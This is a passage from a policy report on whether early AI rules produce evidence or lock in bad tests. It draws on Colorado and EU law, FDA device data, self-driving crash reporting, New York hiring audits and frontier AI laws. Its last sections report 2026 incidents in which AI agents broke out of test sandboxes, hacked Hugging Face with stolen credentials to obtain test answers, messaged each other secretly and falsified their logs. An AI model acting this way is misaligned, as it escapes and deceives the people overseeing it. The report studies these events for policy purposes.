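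The delays' effect on companies' behaviour may matter more than the money. Companies that ignored both deadlines came out ahead, so they have good reason to wait when the next one approaches. Postponing a law once makes a legislature's later deadlines less believable, which reduces the early investment in tests and staff that defenders of early rules count on.

### Evidence or pressure?

Colorado rewrote its 2024 act before enforcing it, so legislators had no evidence from enforcement. They were responding to forecasts of the act's cost, objections from business and the governor, and a lawsuit with federal support. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that reform legislation was already expected within days when the Justice Department joined the case, so federal intervention did not start the rewrite, though it may have affected the content. The new act drops the diversity exemption and the duty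 to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the two features that the Justice Department attacked. But companies that disliked the cost of impact assessments wanted much the same cuts, and the record does not show how much influence the department and the companies each had.

The bill also had support from some of the people the old law was meant to protect. The ACLU of Colorado, a disability coalition and an economic-justice group testified for it, according to the hearing summary from the Colorado General Assembly (2026). Their testimony is less of an endorsement than it seems, because by May they were choosing between a weaker law and one that was on hold and being challenged in court.

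The EU had firmer grounds for its main change, the delay. The standards clearly did not exist, and the amending regulation cites their absence and the late creation of national authorities as reasons for the new dates. Missing standards do not explain some other changes. Lawmakers justified the softer literacy duty by citing "data" on the burden for small companies, but the regulation gives no figures. They took machinery out of the Act's direct reach, citing overlap with the machinery law and the "specific nature" of the sector, an argument that manufacturers in other sectors could also make. Commentators had seen pressure from the Trump administration behind the plan from the start. It seems likely that the missing standards made some delay unavoidable, and that governments and industry used the opportunity to ask for more.

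### Does quick repair disprove freezing?

Neither law stayed frozen. Applying the earlier measure to each provision separately gives a more mixed picture.

| Provision | Adopted | First substantive revision | Did it apply before then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado: duty of care, impact assessments | May 2024 | May 2026, repealed | No |
| EU: requirements for high-risk systems | June 2024 | None by December 2026, only postponed | Not yet |
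| EU: definition of a safety component | June 2024 | July 2026, narrowed | Not in practice |
| EU: AI literacy duty | June 2024 | July 2026, softened | Yes, for almost 18 months |
| EU: list of banned practices | June 2024 | July 2026, extended | Yes, for almost 18 months |

Two years is fast for medical device law, but most of these provisions had not yet taken effect, so changing them is weak evidence about whether early rules get locked in. The literacy duty and the list of bans are better evidence because they were already in force. Legislators revised both promptly, loosening one and tightening the other. This evidence is still limited, since enforcement of most of the Act began only in August 2026 and few companies can have built much around a duty to train staff.

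The cases suggest that early rules have a different weakness, instability. A company cannot plan around a law that may disappear 47 days before it takes effect. Critics can argue that the EU law is both unstable and frozen, though in different parts. Its dates moved, while the requirements that drafters proposed in April 2021 and settled by 2024 will first bind anyone in December 2027. Nobody has shown that those requirements are wrong, but enforcement won't provide much evidence about them until then.

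Defenders of early rules can point to one result of a duty that has not yet taken effect. The standard EN 18286 exists because the Commission requested it, and companies can already use it. Less than a year remains before the new deadline to publish the harder standards, which cover how to test the AI systems themselves.

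## Testing created by binding rules: medical devices, self-driving cars and hiring software

The EU's first AI standard came out before any company had to follow it, so evidence on the effects of mandatory testing has to come from elsewhere, and three older sets of rules provide some. US medical device makers have to satisfy the FDA before selling AI products, companies that test self-driving cars have to report on them, and since July 2023 New York City employers have had to commission audits of some hiring software. In all three fields, some tests or data exist only because a law required them, but their quality varies widely.

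### How much testing AI medical devices receive

Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require a prospective study (one that enrols patients and then follows what happens to them). A maker can often test its software on stored scans that doctors have already read, as the developer in the invented feeding-tube example did with 500 X-rays.

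The law has still created a public record. The FDA lists the AI devices it has authorised, publishes a summary of the evidence for most of them, and runs databases of recalls and of reported malfunctions and injuries. Outside researchers have used these records to assess how well companies tested their products.

Their answers look contradictory at first. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that FDA authorised up to August 2024. For 505 of them (56%) the public documents described a clinical performance study. For 218 there was no such study, and for 180 the documents did not settle the matter. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for stronger evidence in a longer list, which ran to December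 2025:

| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A trial in the public register | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in that register | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial that measured how patients fared | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the gap comes from what each group counted. A company that tests its software on old scans has done a clinical performance study, but it does not have to register a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues also found registered trials mainly through identifiers in FDA's summaries, so they would have missed trials that the summaries did not mention, and their count of 34 is a minimum. Even so, radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and only three of the trials, and 28 of the 34 trials primarily measured accuracy or a similar stand-in for patients' health.

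Medical software can be accurate without helping patients. If it finds more small tumours that doctors would have found a month later and treated equally well, its accuracy score rises but patients gain nothing. Companies have little reason to test whether patients benefit, because insurers generally pay for a cleared device whatever its effect on patients, and investors reward clearance.

The law therefore determines fairly precisely how much testing companies do, because they produce the evidence that FDA's reviewers ask for and seldom much more. The best-known failure that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite shows what can happen without such a requirement. A sepsis prediction model from Epic, which sells hospital record systems, missed 67% of patients who had the condition while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients. The model had reached hospitals without FDA clearance, and independent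 researchers measured its performance only after doctors were using it.

### Recalls and missing studies

If testing before sale matters, poorly tested devices should fail more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, JAMA Health Forum, 2025). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these recalls.

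Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Because some devices were recalled many times, these 79 recalls affected roughly 32 of the 950 products, based on the study's estimate that 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Validation included tests on stored data as well as prospective trials. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers, but did not say what might be wrong with them.

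Ren and colleagues found much the same pattern in their raw counts. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But the gap narrowed after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the products. For a typical radiology device, they estimated a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one, and the uncertainty ranges (1.6–16.8% and 1.2–12.7%) largely overlap.

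The strongest influence in their model was whether the software came with a machine. Companies recalled 12.1% of the combined products and 2.1% of the stand-alone programs. A scanner can fail because of a cable or a motor, regardless of how its AI was validated. Lee, Kramer and colleagues adjusted for the maker's type, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the software came with a machine. Large public companies sell many of the scanners, which may also explain part of the figure for public companies.

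Both studies compare devices that all went through the same system, so neither can show whether the system made AI devices safer than they would otherwise have been. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that watches its products closely will find more faults and recall more devices than one that doesn't. The clinical evidence for the devices is sometimes limited too. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the earlier work that assembled the 903 devices, found that 13 of the 43 recalled ones had a clinical study on record, and that only four of those 13 had details of the study's design.

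### The wait for the first device of its kind

Critics of early rules expect them to be hardest on whoever tries something new. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) tested this on high-risk devices, the class that needs full approval before sale, by comparing the first device in each FDA product category with those that followed it. The study covered approvals from 1977 to 2007. The working paper's sample was 847 approvals in 249 categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

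Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the first company to follow them. Stern estimates that such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first, presumably because they can least afford the wait. Earlier research on new drugs had found the opposite, a slight advantage for the first to apply.

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, the dissertation in which the work first appeared, traces the delay to uncertainty about what an application should contain. Reviewers' need for time to understand an unfamiliar technology explained little of it. FDA sometimes opens a new category for a variation on a device it knows well, as it did in 1997 for certain implanted defibrillators, more than a decade after approving the first implanted defibrillator. Such variations still had the longer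 wait.

For example, companies began applying to sell drug-coated stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, in 2002. FDA published its criteria for judging them in 2008, by which time five companies had applied and four had approval. Across nine types of device, review times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after FDA published such criteria. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, since FDA tends to write criteria once its staff have experience with a device, and experienced staff work faster.

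These results give critics a measure of how much regulating an immature technology can delay pioneers. They also suggest that more detailed rules would help, a remedy critics seldom propose. Companies benefit from knowing exactly which tests the regulator will accept, and pioneers waited because that detail was missing. The stent case also suggests requiring evidence first and adding detailed criteria a few products later, though the six years those criteria took was a long time. Most AI devices avoid the worst of this problem because they use the quicker 510(k) route, where another company has usually gone first.

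### Does checking before sale make devices safer?

The closest thing to a test with a comparison group comes from medical devices that FDA began to regulate less tightly. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares established types of device that FDA moved to a lower regulatory class between 1980 and 2015 with similar types that were not moved. This method, called difference-in-differences, checks whether outcomes for the two groups diverged after the change, having followed similar trends before it.

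When the FDA moved devices such as soft contact lenses from class III to class II, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140–315%. Serious adverse events did not rise significantly. When it moved lower-risk products such as ventilator tubing from class II to class I, where most devices need no review before sale, serious adverse events fell.

Rogers attributes the fall to liability. FDA clearance had given makers some protection in court, and losing that protection gave them a reason to take more care. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which have more to lose in a lawsuit. This is good evidence for Dickinson's preference for courts over regulators, at least for mature products.

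The same study suggests the opposite for new products. Easing the rules early, while engineers are still learning how a device fails, can encourage invention but raise the risk. Review before sale is most useful when nobody yet knows what to look for, which is when critics would prefer to wait. The study covers many kinds of established devices, not AI in particular, so applying it to AI software assumes that the general pattern holds there too.

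### Permits and disengagements

Regulation of self-driving cars began with permits. Nevada's regulations, which took effect in 2012, required a company to show that it had driven 10,000 miles with its technology before it could test on public roads. Google received the first licence that May, after state officials rode in its car around Las Vegas. The state had to examine the car before issuing a permit, but this did not lead to a regular public record of how test cars performed.

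Since September 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to have a permit, a trained driver in the car and $5 million of insurance or its equivalent. Companies must report any collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Once a year they must also report every "disengagement", which the regulation defines as a moment when the technology fails or when safety requires the driver to take over. Driverless tests need a separate permit, available since 2018.

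The annual reports became a way to rank companies, since anyone can divide a company's miles by its disengagements. For 2020, Waymo reported 628,839 miles and 21 disengagements, or about 29,900 miles per disengagement. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported 770,049 miles and 27 disengagements, or about 28,500 miles per disengagement.

Researchers and companies both distrust the measure. Each company decides for itself whether safety required a takeover. A cautious driver who takes over early makes the car look worse, so a company that cares about its ranking has a reason to discourage caution. The measure also stops applying once the technology is good enough for cars to run without a driver.

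The result also depends on which roads a company uses. Suppose its software needs help once every 2,000 miles in a city centre and once every 20,000 miles on a motorway. If the company drives 100,000 miles split evenly between the two, it will report 27 or 28 disengagements, or about one every 3,600 miles. If it drives the same distance the next year with 90% on motorways, it will report nine or ten, or about one every 10,500 miles, nearly tripling its score with the same software.

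Kyle Vogt, who co-founded Cruise, publicly called the measure's value a myth in 2020, when Cruise was scoring well on it. Companies were still filing the reports for 2024, ten years after the rule began. This is a fairly clear case of an early, immature test staying in force, as critics of early rules predict. But those critics expect firms that comply with a rule to defend it, and here the firms complained about it. The damage also seems modest. The reports created some paperwork for companies, and misled newspaper readers more than they misled officials, who also used other information to decide on permits.

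### The federal crash-reporting order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, used an existing power to demand information and sent an order to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The companies had to report serious crashes within 24 hours. The order covered cars that drive themselves (levels 3 to 5 on the scale that Nevada also uses) and cars with level 2 assistance, which steer and control their speed while a driver watches the road.

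NHTSA has revised the order several times. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) came six weeks after the original and only moved reporting to a web form. Another version followed in April 2023. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) made larger changes, which took effect that June:

| | Level 2 assistance | Self-driving systems |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, or any vehicle needs towing |
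| Report by the middle of the next month | Nothing further | Property damage above $1,000, and some smaller crashes |

Either way, the system must have been on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed back control just before the impact. Companies must report crashes they hear about from customers, lawsuits or the press, even if they dispute the account. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

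The current order expires after three years, in April 2028, much like a law with a sunset clause. It takes its definitions from the April 2021 edition of the engineers' scale, whereas Nevada's statute starts from the 2016 edition. NHTSA can update its reference whenever it reissues the order.

Easy revision also made crash reports harder to compare over time. The 2025 version dropped some crashes that earlier versions had covered, so a fall in reports after June 2025 could reflect safer cars or just narrower reporting requirements. Researchers need to analyze the periods before and after the change separately.

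NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public page for the data, describes a more basic problem. Some carmakers' vehicles send data to the company within minutes of a crash, while other carmakers learn of a crash only if the owner complains. If two makers each had 100 reportable crashes, and one heard about 95 of them and the other about 20, the maker with better monitoring would look nearly five times as dangerous. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, so the order produces crash counts but not crash rates.

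### What the crash reports have shown and changed

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which has allowed one of the few rigorous uses of the data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used the crash reports Waymo had filed under the federal order to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. The study covered trips with nobody behind the wheel up to January 2025, and adjusted the human rates to match the places, kinds of road and types of vehicle in Waymo's service.

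Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where there were 96% fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types.

The work appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal, but its authors work for Waymo and the mileage is Waymo's own. The duty to report reduces that concern for the crash count, though not for the mileage, because Waymo could not leave out a crash without risking a fine. The results cover only Waymo's cars. The order let outsiders see how safe those cars were, but the results don't show that it made them safer, since Waymo might have built the same car without it.

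Some reports also led to changes in cars. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo after 22 incidents, including collisions with gates and chains. The agency had learned of some through the order and others from the public. Waymo changed its software while the investigation was open, and in May 2025 it formally recalled about 1,200 vehicles for the fault. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog.

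In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, the company recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. The reporting order didn't reveal the fault, since state officials and journalists were already asking questions, but it attached a financial penalty to concealing it.

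So the order mainly measures crashes, and it has led to design changes when NHTSA followed up with its separate power to investigate defects and press for recalls. Outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens. In September 2026 the agency began investigating comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to ordinary cars, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Comma.ai must report crashes under the order, but NHTSA also learns of fatal crashes from police and the public, so the order may not have prompted the investigation.

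The agency has also begun to move from collecting reports to setting requirements. In July 2026 its head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing rules on how such cars behave on the road. The federal regulatory agenda, published by the White House budget office (OMB), lists a plan to ask for comments on tests of driving ability that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable".

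Defenders of early rules would call this regulatory learning, since a duty to report came in 2021 and a proposal for proper tests five years later. The sequence fits their argument for process rules quite well. It also shows how slow the learning can be, since the agency is still asking how to measure good driving.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, adopted in 2021, requires employers to commission an independent audit of certain hiring tools every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates before using the tool. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology, called it one of the first laws in the world to mandate independent bias audits of algorithms. The city delayed enforcement until 5 July 2023 while the department wrote the detailed rules.

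The audit centres on the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 180 of 800 women (22.5%), the impact ratio for women is 22.5 divided by 30, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but need not calculate it by age or disability.

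The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool scores 0.75 can publish the result and keep using it, though a rejected candidate might cite the figure in a discrimination suit. In some circumstances the auditor may use data pooled from several employers, so an employer's published ratio may not describe its own applicants.

It is hard to decide who must comply. The statute covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Those words could cover many tools, but the department's regulations, which appear alongside City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), define them narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

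An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, the interview 30% and the CV 30% must therefore commission an audit. If it gave the score 30%, and the interview and CV 35% each, it would not need one, even if the same software sorted the same candidates. Few employers write down such weights, and each decides for itself whether it needs an audit, without having to tell anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for what a job applicant could find. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice, both under 5%. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. They called this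 situation "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but this does not show that hiring software in New York is mostly fair. An employer with a poor result has a strong incentive to avoid publishing it, either by deciding that its tool does not outweigh other factors or by no longer using the tool. The published figures are therefore nearly useless for estimating bias across the city, however carefully each auditor worked.

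In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department that enforces Local Law 144. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible cases among the same companies (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most to identify violations by employers that had disclosed nothing.

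DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints badly. Relying on complaints was a poor plan anyway, because candidates who never see a notice don't know that software has rejected them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the department has agreed to most of the recommendations. Better enforcement would catch more employers that plainly break the rule, but to reach those that have stayed within the narrow definition, the department would have to rewrite its own regulation.

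No study has shown that the law made hiring fairer. It did create paid work for auditors and a standard way to calculate a ratio, which are a minimal form of testing infrastructure.

### Why some duties yield evidence and others paperwork

| Duty | What triggers it | Format | Who checks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review of AI devices | A company wants to sell a product | A set list of documents, but studies of many designs | FDA staff, before sale | Tests on patients, and how often doctors use each device |
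| California disengagement reports | The company judges that safety required a takeover | A yearly report | The state collects them but seldom contests a company's judgement | How difficult the miles were |
| Federal crash reports | A listed kind of crash with the system on | One web form | NHTSA, with fines and recalls | Miles driven |
| New York hiring audits | The employer judges that a tool outweighs other factors | One ratio, scattered across employers' websites | A city department, largely after complaints | A list of employers that use such tools |

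What triggers a requirement seems to matter most. An airbag either deployed or it did not, and a company that wants to sell a device has to apply. In the two weaker schemes, the company decides whether an event or a tool is covered, and the company benefits from deciding that it isn't. Officials can challenge that decision only if they learn about it.

A common format helps much less without such a trigger. New York specified its ratio more exactly than FDA specifies a clinical study, but got 18 audits from 391 employers. FDA's requirements are loose, but researchers could still make some comparisons across hundreds of products because every maker had to submit a file. When a rule has both a good trigger and a common format, as the crash order does, outsiders can combine the reports with other data and do their own research.

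Reports lead to safer products when a regulator checks them. NHTSA could investigate a pattern of crashes, and a recall could follow. New York's department can fine employers but can't order them to fix a biased tool, and California's officials could learn little from a disengagement count even when they wanted to.

These cases support the view that a rule's design matters more than its timing, though timing also matters. The crash order and the hiring law date from the same year and both regulated immature technology, but only the crash order produced usable evidence. The disengagement reports support critics' worry that companies will keep producing results from an outdated test. Defenders have the stronger argument on crash data and the public record of devices, little of which would exist without a legal duty.

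The recall records and the federal crash reports also don't show how many patients or miles lie behind them, so researchers can count failures but can't calculate failure rates from these records alone. California does require companies to report their test miles, but it pairs them with a count of takeovers, and each company decides for itself which takeovers to count. Waymo published its driverless mileage although the federal order did not require it, which made it possible to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. NHTSA has reissued its order three times since 2021 without requiring every company to report that mileage.

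## What frontier AI developers changed under binding rules

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have been under binding AI rules for much less time than device makers or carmakers. China's duties began in August 2023, the EU's in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's start on 1 January 2027. The rules faced a hard test very early, in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at several of these companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations.

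### What each rule demands

China's measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer it to the public. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the internet regulator, and in practice it cannot launch until the regulator accepts the filing. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which a national standards committee issued in February 2024, set out the test. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

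This rule has the clearest trigger and pass mark of the four, and companies would have had little reason to build those question banks without it. But the test mostly covers content, such as political subversion or discrimination, and doesn't measure whether a model can hack a computer. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their scores. The measures also exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

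The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models, identified mainly by training compute, must also test them, though the Act does not specify which tests to run. These providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

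The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail to the rules for companies that choose to sign it. Under its safety chapter, signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. They also use outside evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

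The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger.

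SB 53 requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a company could in principle comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

Legislators also rewrote New York's RAISE Act before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main remaining differences, according to the law firm Davis Polk, are that New York allows 72 hours to report an incident where California allows 15 days, creates a developer-funded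 office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and does not protect whistleblowers. Legislators had already removed an early draft's requirement that developers hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

| Rule | Duties begin | Testing | What the public sees | Incident reports | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
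| China, generative AI measures | August 2023 | Security assessment before public launch | A list of registered services | Illegal content, to the regulator | Suspension of the service |
| EU, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Model evaluations, for the most powerful models | Summary of training data | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Up to 3% of yearly sales, since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Framework, and a report with each model | Critical incidents, within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
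| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Framework, and a report with each model | Critical incidents, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### What companies were already doing

Most of these duties closely resemble practices that the leading companies had started voluntarily. Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments to publish such frameworks by February 2025. These frameworks and promises came before the EU's duties began, and more than a year before California's.

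California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that publishing frameworks was already an industry best practice among the major developers, and justified the law by adding that not all companies' reporting was consistent or sufficient. The law also accepts a system card, the document that leading companies already published with a new model, as a valid report. So if SB 53 changed what companies publish, the change should be easiest to see among companies that had lagged behind.

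xAI published only a draft framework in February 2025 and released Grok 4 that July without a report on its safety testing. It signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code at the end of July, and in August, when the EU's duties began, it published a finished framework and a report on Grok 4. The timing is consistent with the law having caused these changes. But xAI had also made the Seoul promise, and researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised it in July, so peer pressure could also explain them.

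Government testing of models also began on a voluntary basis. Britain set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States set one up alongside Executive Order 14110. Neither could compel a company to hand over a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the American institute test their models before release. The institute outlived the order under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so a binding order helped to start it but was not needed to keep it going. This is one of the better arguments that testing infrastructure does not depend on legal duties, although a voluntary institute can examine only what companies choose to show it.

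Comparing companies that signed the Code with those that did not gives only weak evidence of its effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025, and Meta refused. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates nine AI companies. According to the index, three signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger limits. With so few companies, a modest effect of the Code would be impossible to detect. The comparison is also biased, because a company that already did most of what the Code asks had the least reason to refuse it.

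### Which promises the law could hold

A law that enforces companies' own plans still lets them weaken their promises. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

California's SB 53 can hold a company to a safety promise only while the promise stays in the company's framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to stop training any model that can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. If a model can do this and the company keeps training it, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. But the company can avoid the penalty by deleting the promise first, as long as it publishes the new framework within 30 days with a reason for the change. The fine is also small for these companies, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue, because the duty covers only those with revenue above $500 million.

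Still, voluntary frameworks had carried no legal penalty, and an outside group soon tried to invoke the new one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own framework. OpenAI disputed this. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Before 2026, the same complaint would have been about a broken promise, and officials would have had little to investigate except possible deception of customers.

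When OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company in 2025, it also made commitments that it could not drop on its own. It signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks reports this in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico. Bonta had leverage because OpenAI needed approval for the restructuring. A government can sometimes bind one company this way without passing an AI law, though the agreement did not prevent the Hugging Face hack the following summer.

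### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and put them in a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched outside software, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network, and reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get the test answers or find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

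METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated alongside Redwood Research with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board and used it to leave each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents falsified parts of their own activity logs.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests days later and disclosed it on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs soon afterwards. Anthropic's model had entered the systems of three organisations.

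By then OpenAI had owed duties under the EU's AI Act for almost a year and under SB 53 for more than six months, but neither law prevented the attack. SB 53 did require OpenAI to have a written plan for this type of danger, though such a plan does not guarantee a secure sandbox. Under the law, a developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

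OpenAI made its most visible changes after the attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model it judged might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, until it had stronger security controls.

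No AI law ordered these pauses. SB 53 may have contributed to the one on Astra, because it makes a company's framework enforceable and OpenAI's framework may have called for the pause. But OpenAI also had to answer for an embarrassing breach and reassure customers, and an attorney general was taking an interest. With so many possible motives, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI would have paused without the law.

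### Why California's law did not require a report

SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways:

1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and death or injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

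The Hugging Face attack does not meet the first three criteria. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt. An unsupervised cyberattack and escape from the developer's control are both kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

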